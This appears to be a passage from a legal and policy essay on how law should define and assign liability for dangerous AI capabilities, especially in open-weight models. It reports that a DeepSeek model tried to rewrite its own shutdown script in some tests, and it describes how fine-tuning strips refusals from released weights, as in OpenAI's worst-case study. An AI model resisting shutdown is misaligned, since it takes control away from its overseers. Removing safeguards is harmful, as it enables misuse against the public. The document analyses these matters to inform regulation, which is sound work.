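Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests. The developer can update its filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this to other people's copies.

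A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still tends to refuse them after someone downloads its weights, but people can remove this behavior. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards. A test of an open-weight model should therefore ignore its safeguards, as Executive Order 14110 did for every model it covered.

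Removing a provider's filters can change test results substantially. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. These tests measured the model's behaviour rather than the limits of its ability, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the unfiltered version.

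Release is also permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". If Heron had been a hosted model, its developer could have responded to the hobbyist's scaffold in June by adding filters or suspending access. If the weights had been public since March, the scaffold would have worked on every copy, and a recall order would have removed only the copies held by people willing to comply.

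The capability test for an open-weight model should cover more than what ordinary users can bring out, but it should limit which downloaders count. Some people conclude instead that the model should count as having a capability if any downloader at all could bring it out.

### Many groups and one success

Suppose N groups independently try to bring a prohibited ability out of the same model, and each has probability p of succeeding. As with repeated attempts by one attacker, the chance of at least one success is

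1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 5,000 groups has an independent 0.1% chance of eliciting the ability, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. A regulator who tested the model with one typical group would almost certainly see that group fail, even though some other group would almost certainly elicit the ability.

| Chance of success per group | 100 groups | 1,000 groups | 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
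| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

One group's success may be enough to do the damage, because it can upload its altered copy for everyone else. N should count only the groups that would try, and there are far fewer of those than downloads. Some may have no bad intent, since a team training a model for ordinary security work could bring out a dangerous ability as a by-product.

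The groups won't be independent. For one thing, they all face the same obstacles, which lowers the chance that any of them succeeds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model can't do the task and a 10% chance that it can, in which case each group has a 1% chance of success. The average chance per group is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of the 5,000 succeeds is about 10%, down from the 99% it would be if the groups were independent.

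Groups also learn from one another, which raises the chance that at least one of them will elicit a dangerous capability. If someone publishes a partial result that raises each group's chance from 0.1% to 1%, 500 groups are about as likely to produce a success as 5,000 were before.

Even without sharing, groups differ in ability. If ten groups each have a 50% chance of success and the other 4,990 have none, the average chance is again 0.1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. A regulator therefore learns more by finding out what the most capable groups can do than by counting downloads.

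The formula itself is a poor legal test. To keep the overall risk from 5,000 independent groups below 5%, a developer would have to show that each group's chance was below about 0.001%. Showing this would take roughly 300,000 failed projects, by the calculation used earlier for failed trials.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI tested what an able attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights it was about to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the model to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The paper assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but not the resources to train a similar model from scratch. This attacker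 is effectively a reference actor, though the paper doesn't use that term, and has much more money than the team in the Heron law.

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. One round of training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving general ability. For biology, they added specialist data and trained the model to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

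They compared the result with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but it fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, its average score was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

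In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. The model scored below o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. It often failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a good approach, and extra practice at hacking didn't fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one working on a live network would probably attract attention.

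OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public.

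The study may have underestimated the model. The researchers used limited training data and simple scaffolds, and they did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond other open-weight models, because they did not fine-tune those models. The negative result is also more than a year old, and any regulator can repeat the test with current methods because the weights are public.

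### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can undo safety training, a developer might do better never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords. In one version, a small language model then decided which of the flagged documents to remove from the data for the last phase of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

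The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading methods of making models "unlearn" material withstand at most several hundred steps.

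The attack used only 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion the models had trained on, and less than the smallest of the three retraining budgets applied earlier to Kestrel, Plover and Gannet. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more.

They think good data may be the real obstacle. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and data for a real weapon might be harder to assemble. That would stop most amateurs, but not a team with $500,000, and it would stop even fewer people once somebody had made and shared such a dataset.

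Filtering also failed when the questions included the relevant passage, because the filtered models could find the answer there. Another safeguard stopped them from doing so, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. In a legal dispute, the control test suggested for Curlew would show whether the ability came from the model or from the documents.

OpenAI roughly halved some of gpt-oss's biology training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model whose data had not been reduced in this way. This result probably differs from that of O'Brien and colleagues because halving a subject leaves plenty to learn from, while they tried to remove nearly all of it. Their models were small, however, and they used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability. A more capable model might infer the missing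 facts. Filtering also seems less promising for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill.

### Tests before release in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Its account, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do, and tests by four outside organisations. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

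DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, went further on paper. On 3 December it published a policy that requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, describes how the company would test every model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its hosted service. It would then place the model in one of three tiers for each type of risk:

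- **L1:** weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after routine tests.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the leading models of any kind. DeepSeek must first analyse how close the model is to a set of "red lines".
- **L3:** at or above the level of the leading models. DeepSeek must not publish the weights unless that analysis shows an adequate, documented safety margin.

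By the next day the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies.

The tests of gpt-oss and Inkling show that developers can examine an open-weight model as an attacker would before releasing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning but finds it unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

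### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek all compare a new model with those already available. The argument is that banning a model protects nobody if people can already download a similar one that does the same dangerous task.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report requested by Executive Order 14110. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA considered the risks of publishing weights separately from the risks of AI in general and concluded that the government should not restrict the availability of weights. It proposed collecting and evaluating evidence first, and FedScoop reported that restrictions on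 access remained a possible later step.

NTIA acknowledged the limits of its analysis. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes it as finding that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" and as offering "relatively little insight" into future models. President Trump later revoked the order behind the report. Zhang, writing in June 2026, found that governments still had no clear mechanism for moving from monitoring to restrictions.

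Open-weight models have become much more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best of them about a year behind the best closed models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked first on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later.

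The main weakness of the marginal-risk test is that it can allow a large increase in risk through a series of small ones. Suppose that eliciting a prohibited ability costs $2 million with the best open-weight model, and a regulator allows any release that lowers this cost by no more than 10%. After 14 such releases, each of which passes the test, the cost is $2 million × 0.9¹⁴, or about $458,000, which is within the $500,000 budget in the Heron law. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

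A fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, would prevent the drift. But if a foreign company then released a much more dangerous model, a fixed baseline would keep blocking models that added no further risk. The regulator should be able to raise the baseline, but only through a published decision, so that the least careful developer in the world doesn't set it for everyone. The regulator would also have to measure existing models as thoroughly as new ones, and the US government has already begun testing Chinese open-weight models.

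### Whether the any-downloader test is a ban

Taken literally, "anyone" turns the test into the merely possible standard, because a wealthy government can download a model and retrain it completely. Every large open-weight model then fails the test, including Gannet.

Losing open-weight models would be a serious loss. People can run them on their own machines, keeping their data private and avoiding dependence on a company that might raise its prices or withdraw the service. Researchers outside the large companies can examine how the models work, and Thinking Machines Lab says this access has revealed how shallow many safeguards are. Defenders benefit too. The team that won a US government contest for automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. The overall effect on security is uncertain, because an attacker can exploit any single flaw that defenders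 fail to find and repair.

The objection that the law blocks too much is much weaker against a test based on the most capable *likely* downloader. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by assuming an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and still released it. A more capable model might fail such a test, but if a realistic group could use it to cause a disaster, the law is meant to block it. People who still think the law blocks too much should challenge the test's choice of attacker or level of harm.

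A model that fails can still be offered to users. Thinking Machines Lab suggests widening access in stages, from a small group of monitored users to the general public, and then releasing the weights if the evidence supports it. It also suggests hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt a model while the provider keeps the weights and can still revoke access. Customers lose some of the privacy and independence that make open models attractive, but keep many of the other uses.

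### One standard with a different reference actor

Open release doesn't need a fourth definition of capability. The reasonably elicitable standard will do, with a different reference actor.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the service offers | The weights themselves |
| Developer's filters | Relevant if the law regulates the service | Irrelevant |
| Skill and budget | A realistic attacker among the customers | The ablest group likely to download the model |
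| Period | Until the next review, when the developer can still act | Several years after release |

Suppose the Heron law still assumed a team of five engineers with $500,000 and three months for hosted models, but a group with $2 million and a year for open-weight ones. Fine-tuning Bittern to reach the threshold would take $900,000 and five months, so its developer could legally host it but not publish the weights.

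To choose the larger budget, a legislature should estimate how many groups would seriously try to misuse such a model and what they could spend. If there are probably thousands with $10,000, a few dozen with $2 million and none with $100 million, $2 million is a defensible figure. A budget alone doesn't fully describe an attacker, since a rich group with no biologists may be less dangerous than a poor one with several. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

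The hardest choice is how far ahead to look. If all costs halve every six months, they fall 16-fold in two years, so a group with $2 million then could afford work that costs $32 million at release. A two-year horizon therefore covers Kestrel and Plover, the two general models, but not Gannet, which would cost $100 million to retrain. Over three years costs fall 64-fold and the equivalent figure is $128 million, so the law would also cover Gannet and become another test of size.

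Gannet would stay legal under the second condition suggested earlier, that the model itself must save an attacker a substantial share of the cost. For an open-weight model, the law should measure that saving against the best alternative in the baseline, either another open-weight model or training from scratch. The marginal-risk argument is most useful in this limited role, because it can spare harmless models without excusing a dangerous one just because it is only slightly more capable than the one before it.

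## What a developer should have foreseen

If a law assumes a reference actor with a larger budget, careful developers will more often release models that turn out to be over the threshold. Whether such a developer also deserves a fine, a lawsuit or a prison sentence depends largely on what it knew or should have known. Courts have long decided questions of that kind, and a California court interpreting SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" would probably start with those decisions.

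Suppose a developer hosts another invented model, Siskin, and lets customers fine-tune it. Before the release in January, it spent $400,000 testing whether Siskin could take control of a hardened network, and Siskin never did. In October criminals fine-tune Siskin with a recipe that costs $30,000 to run, and use it to shut down a hospital's network. A patient dies. No other affordable method would have worked, so the developer's position depends on who knew about the recipe in January:

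- **Published:** a university team had described it in a paper the year before.
- **Secret:** two rival laboratories were using it, but neither had told anyone outside.
- **Not yet invented:** nobody thought of it until August, when a researcher posted it online.

Under the Heron law, Siskin was over the threshold in January if the recipe was published, because five engineers with $500,000 could have used it. If the recipe was secret, Siskin was over the threshold only if those engineers could have worked it out themselves. Two laboratories had done so, which is some evidence that the engineers could have too. If nobody had invented the recipe, Siskin crossed the threshold in August.

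### The Wagon Mound cases

The leading test of foreseeability in English law comes from a case about an oil spill in Sydney Harbour. The freighter Wagon Mound leaked furnace oil because someone had failed to close a valve. The oil drifted to a wharf where a dock company was repairing ships, and welding sparks set it alight. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The dock company had itself insisted that the ship must have spilled petrol, solely because the spill had caught fire.

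The dock company lost its negligence claim on final appeal from Australia to the Privy Council in London, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). Under an earlier English case, *Re Polemis*, a careless defendant had to pay for every direct consequence, however unlikely. Viscount Simonds replaced that rule with one limiting liability to the kind of damage a reasonable person should have foreseen. The oil had also fouled the company's slipways, which was foreseeable, but that did not make the operator liable for the fire.

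Siskin's developer needed to foresee only the kind of harm, though it would argue that nobody could have foreseen the recipe. It had tested Siskin for network attacks because it was worried about them. The criminals' involvement wouldn't necessarily excuse the developer. Simonds also said that a defendant who could reasonably foresee the intervening events should not escape liability just because the damage was indirect. Using the tests as evidence wouldn't leave the developer worse off than one that never tested, since companies' published safety policies name network attacks as a main danger.

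A developer that foresaw a harm isn't negligent if it took reasonable precautions. In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), the owners of ships damaged in the same fire won their own case. Lord Reid relied on findings that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil ought to have known it could ignite on water, if only in very exceptional circumstances (quoted in e-lawresources, *The Wagon Mound No.2*). A reasonable person may neglect a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. There was no such reason here, because discharging the oil was illegal and wasted money.

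The two cases ended in different findings about the same oil partly because the dock company had a reason not to prove that the fire was foreseeable. If the ship's engineer should have foreseen it, so should the dock's manager, who had let the welding continue. Under the law at the time, the manager's failure to foresee the fire would have defeated the company's claim. A finding that nobody could have foreseen a model's capability may also depend on what the parties chose to prove, and a regulator should be free to reopen it with better evidence.

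Releasing a model, unlike spilling oil, has benefits, so a court would have to weigh the cost of more testing. The American judge Learned Hand had expressed this kind of weighing as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the chance that it would prevent the harm, and L the size of the harm. Suppose another $200,000 of testing had a 5% chance of preventing $20 million in harm. It was worth $1 million, and the developer should have done it. With a 0.5% chance it was worth only $100,000, and stopping was reasonable. Publication of the recipe raises P sharply, because testers then know what to try.

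### Cracks that nobody could see

On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both came out paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped into two of them through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous and had checked each ampoule for cracks. He did not know that invisible cracks were possible, and neither did most competent anaesthetists in Britain. A textbook first drew their attention to the risk in 1951.

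The men lost *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital could not complain if it was found negligent for continuing the practice after the textbook's warning. If nobody had yet invented the recipe in January, Siskin's developer was in Graham's position at that time. By October, two months after the recipe appeared online, the developer was more like a hospital that had ignored the textbook.

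*Roe* also bears on whether a developer should have known about a method its rivals used. A deep dye in the phenol would have revealed the leaks. Some hospitals and the anaesthetic's manufacturer already used one, and American publications had mentioned colouring. Graham had never heard of the precaution, and Lord Justice Somervell thought it wrong to infer negligence only because other hospitals took it. The argument for excusing a developer is stronger if its rivals kept their method secret.

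Somervell also noted how easy it would have been for Graham to use the dye, since he only had to ask a nurse to add it. He had no motive to leave it out if he had any idea that it might protect his patients. A court can't give an AI developer the same benefit of the doubt, because a ban on certain capabilities gives the developer a reason not to look for them.

### When a whole industry tests too little

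A developer might also defend itself by showing that its competitors tested no harder. A similar defence failed after two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Four other tows had taken shelter in time. The two tugs missed the government's twice-daily weather broadcasts because their masters' private radios weren't working and the owner had supplied none. Only one company on the coast regularly equipped its tugs with radios.

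In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs responsible for not carrying working radios, even though tugs did not generally carry them. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and crews had no other way to learn of some dangers. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that when some people had thought a device necessary, the others were "too slack".

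Hand's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Somervell's view of the other hospitals, but the tug owner knew about storms and radios, while Graham did not know about the danger the dye would have revealed. AI developers know that weak testing misses capabilities, so a developer that skipped fine-tuning or set a low token cap could be negligent even if every competitor did the same. But Hand was writing about devices anyone could buy, so his reasoning wouldn't oblige a developer to use a method that only its rivals had.

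The carelessness must also have affected the outcome. One tug's master testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like that evening's. If Siskin's developer had spent only $4,000 on testing, the patient's family would still have to show that proper tests would have found the capability. Such tests probably wouldn't have found it before anyone invented the recipe. A regulator can avoid this difficulty by penalising inadequate testing regardless of what better tests would have found.

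### New Jersey's two answers

Negligence law leaves the victims of an unforeseeable danger without compensation. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), New Jersey's highest court refused to accept that result for workers made ill by asbestos. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold their products. A Texas judge had already concluded that the industry knew of the danger as early as the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey court assumed that the manufacturers were right and held that this was no defence.

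Justice Pashman reasoned that strict liability, unlike negligence, concerns the product rather than the seller's conduct, and the product was unsafe regardless of what anyone knew. Manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. Liability would also encourage safety research, since what can be discovered at a given time depends partly on how much industry spends on it. And juries would not have to hear experts speculate about what could have been learned in a particular year.

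The arguments about research and trials apply strongly to AI. Developers do much of the work on elicitation, and an industry that neglected it could keep its models' dangers undiscoverable. A trial about what a competent team could have got out of Siskin in January would involve the kind of speculation Pashman wanted to avoid. Under his approach, the developer could not plead ignorance in any of the three situations.

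Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth were grey because she had taken a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child, and the manufacturer, Lederle, said it had not known of the side effect. Justice Schreiber held that a seller generally has to warn only of dangers it knew about or could reasonably have discovered. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," he wrote. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), the federal District Court for New Jersey wrote that *Feldman* had "dramatically altered" the state's position.

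*Feldman* still sets a demanding standard. A manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field, keep up with research and take users' complaints seriously. It also has to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because it is the expert and often does the testing. Siskin's developer would almost certainly lose if the recipe was published. If the recipe was secret, the developer would have a good defence unless there had been public signs of the danger, such as a rival's announcement, without an explanation of the method, that a similar model had broken into a hardened network.

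Evidence about similar products can be enough to make a danger foreseeable. The court found that Lederle knew enough by November 1962, when it proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first left Feldman's drug out of the warning because there was almost no specific evidence about it, but the trial judge had told the jury that relying on the FDA would not excuse Lederle. A developer that knew the recipe worked on models like Siskin should not wait for proof about Siskin, even if a regulator has cleared the model. *Feldman* may also require a seller to take reasonable steps to warn customers about dangers it discovers later. If so, the developer would have had to respond to the August post.

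### Europe's development-risk defence

European law also makes manufacturers liable without fault, but the "development-risk defence" excuses them if nobody could have discovered the defect. The European Commission complained that Britain had weakened the 1985 product liability directive by referring to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Court of Justice rejected the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), but explained how the defence works. The producer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere in the world at the time would not have revealed the defect, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the producer itself knew.

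The European Court of Justice left national courts to decide what "accessible" means. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had suggested that research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal might not count as accessible. An AI model can now translate such an article in minutes, so the answer would probably be different today if the article were online. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London suggested that unpublished research held inside one company's laboratory could be inaccessible. That reasoning would help Siskin's developer if the recipe was secret.

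The same judgment could hurt the developer on another point. The judge held that the blood authorities could not use the defence because they knew that some donations would infect patients with hepatitis, even though they could not tell which ones. Every AI developer knows that some models have capabilities that testers have missed. If a court treated that general knowledge as knowledge of the defect, the defence would hardly ever protect a developer. A court could avoid this by requiring knowledge of a more specific risk, such as the risk that models of Siskin's type can break into networks after fine-tuning.

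The defence also has no explicit limit on cost. In March, the cheapest known way to bring out Heron's capability cost $2 million. A court might well find it reasonable not to spend that much, and so reject a negligence claim. But the capability was discoverable, so the developer might still be liable under the directive.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it online, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a company is acting commercially when it publishes a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services.

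The new directive keeps the development-risk defence but extends the relevant period to cover the time the product is within the manufacturer's control. The ability to supply software updates counts as control. Siskin's developer could update its hosted model at any time, so the August post would probably defeat the defence for an attack in October. If the developer had published Siskin's weights, the family could argue that it still had control because it could release a new version. The developer would reply that a new version would not change the copies people already have. Member states can also withhold the defence, within limits.

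A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A ban on certain capabilities would probably make a defect much easier to prove for any model over the threshold. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for work, so the patient's family could sue, but the hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive.

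### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In a criminal case, what the developer actually knew matters much more. *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically. Its owner, Harold Staples, said that it had never done so for him and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury that Staples's knowledge was irrelevant, but the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machinegun. Its reasons included the maximum sentence of ten years and the large number of Americans who own guns innocently.

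Under the same approach, Siskin's developer would be guilty only if it knew what Siskin could do. The published paper would be evidence of that knowledge, but would not be enough if nobody at the company had connected it with Siskin. But a developer that had watched Siskin break into a network could not escape liability by saying it thought the model was legal, because *Staples* requires knowledge of the facts, not of the law.

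In *Staples*, the Court interpreted a statute that did not mention knowledge, so a legislature can explicitly set a different rule. A prosecutor might also argue that a leading AI model is more like a hand grenade than a rifle, and that its owner should therefore expect strict regulation. That argument is fairly strong against a large developer but weak against an ordinary customer.

American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which limits how much a knowledge requirement may reward a developer for not looking. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who cancelled a fine-tuning test because the early results looked alarming would probably meet both conditions, but one who never budgeted for the test probably would not.

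### Strict about the model, lenient about honest mistakes

The table sets out how the developer would probably fare under each approach, and which capability standard that approach most resembles.

| Approach | Published | Secret | Not yet invented | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | At fault if a competent expert would have found and tried it | Probably not at fault | Not at fault in January, but perhaps by October | Reasonably elicitable |
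| *Feldman* | Liable | Liable unless it proves it could not reasonably have known | Not liable for January, but may have to warn from August | Reasonably elicitable, with the burden on the developer |
| *Beshada* | Liable | Liable | Liable | Merely possible, once harm has occurred |
| EU development-risk defence | No defence | Probably a defence | Defence for January, probably lost by October | Reasonably elicitable, with no limit on cost |
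| *Staples* | Guilty only if it knew | Guilty only if it knew | Guilty only if it knew | Demonstrated, and known to the developer |

A statute can use different rows for different purposes. Siskin can shut down a hospital whether its developer was careless or unlucky, so the regulator should be able to restrict it in either case. Punishment should depend on fault, because a fine can't make a company use a recipe that doesn't exist yet, and few people would think it fair to imprison an engineer for someone else's later invention. The law can therefore classify models without regard to fault, fine developers that tested carelessly, and reserve prison for people who knew what the model could do.

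Developers will object that losing a leading model would cost them more than any fine. That is a good reason to choose the mildest restriction that works, but it doesn't justify leaving the capability available to criminals. For Siskin, suspending customers' fine-tuning might be enough.

Pashman's argument about research is harder to answer. A developer that pays nothing for dangers no one could have discovered has less reason to look for new elicitation methods. The law could make developers compensate victims regardless of fault but fine them only for carelessness. But compensation is a weak incentive when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, so the power to restrict a model before it causes harm matters most for the worst harms.

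The burden of proof can also vary with the consequence. For civil fines, it makes sense to follow *Feldman* and require the developer to prove that it tested properly, since it has the records. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove knowledge. Missing records would hurt a developer in the civil case but might help it avoid a criminal conviction, so failing to keep them should be a separate offence.

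## When later methods reveal a capability

Heron's developer could test carefully, keep every record and still learn in September that its model does something the law forbids. A court would then have to decide whether the breach began with the release in March, when the better scaffold appeared in June, or when somebody tried that scaffold in September. Fines, compensation and a government's position under a treaty could all depend on the date.

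### Models that improved without retraining

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Two days later an outside company, Poetiq, announced preliminary results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq had built a refinement loop in which the model proposes an answer, software checks it against worked examples, and the model uses the errors to try again. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test, verified that the loop raised Gemini's score from 31% to 54%. The loop also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

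A better scaffold can make a model cheaper to run as well as more capable. In *StarHarness* (August 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues had a coding agent read the records of failed runs and rewrite the scaffold around GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. After four accepted changes, the model's score on ITBench, a test of diagnosing faults in cloud software, rose from 40% to 75%, and the cost per task fell by 17%. The score rose by 31.7 percentage points on tasks not used in developing the scaffold, so the agent had not simply tailored it to the questions. Without further changes, the same scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score from 50.8% to 78.7% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 25.6% to 70%. One better scaffold could therefore push several models over a threshold at once.

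More computing time helps much more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2026) reports tests of six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with larger token budgets. On FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, although there were only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points.

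Feedback also increased the gains from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, submitting repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. A network attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, but someone designing a pathogen may not.

None of these tests measures a prohibited ability, but attackers also build scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and warns that such a shift could push a model over a threshold. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average.

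### New law and new evidence

The usual rule against retroactive laws forbids applying a new prohibition to an earlier act. A developer might invoke it to argue that a discovery in September can't make a release in March illegal, but the rule doesn't forbid using new evidence to prove what was already true in March.

In a familiar example from sport, anti-doping laboratories store athletes' samples, and the World Anti-Doping Code allows ten years to bring a case. Laboratories retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics with more sensitive methods, and the International Olympic Committee took back dozens of medals. The drugs were already banned when the athletes competed, and the samples had contained traces of them all along.

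In international law, the leading statement on how to judge rights when the law changes over time comes from Max Huber, the arbitrator in *Island of Palmas* (1928), a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over an island south of the Philippines. The United States argued that Spain had acquired the island by discovering it in the sixteenth century and had ceded it to the United States in 1898. Huber held that a court must judge the creation of a right by the law in force at the time, so sixteenth-century law decided what discovery had given Spain. But whether the right continued to exist depended on the law as it developed, and by the nineteenth century a state had to exercise authority over territory to keep it. Huber ruled for the Netherlands because it had exercised authority over the island and Spain had not.

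Huber's rule on creating rights would protect a release in March from a ban adopted in May. His rule on keeping rights suggests that a clearance granted in March is not a permanent right to supply the model. The American lawyer Philip Jessup objected at the time that states would constantly have to re-examine their title to every piece of territory. This objection is serious for borders, which are supposed to stay settled, but much weaker for AI models, because elicitation costs can fall so quickly that a regulator should want regular re-examination.

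Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it came into force for that state, unless the parties intend otherwise. If a company released Heron before a treaty took effect and still hosts it afterwards, the treaty can cover the hosting from that day, because that situation continues. Under Article 13 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state likewise breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound it when it acted. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

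Criminal law is stricter. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and governments can't suspend this rule even in an emergency.

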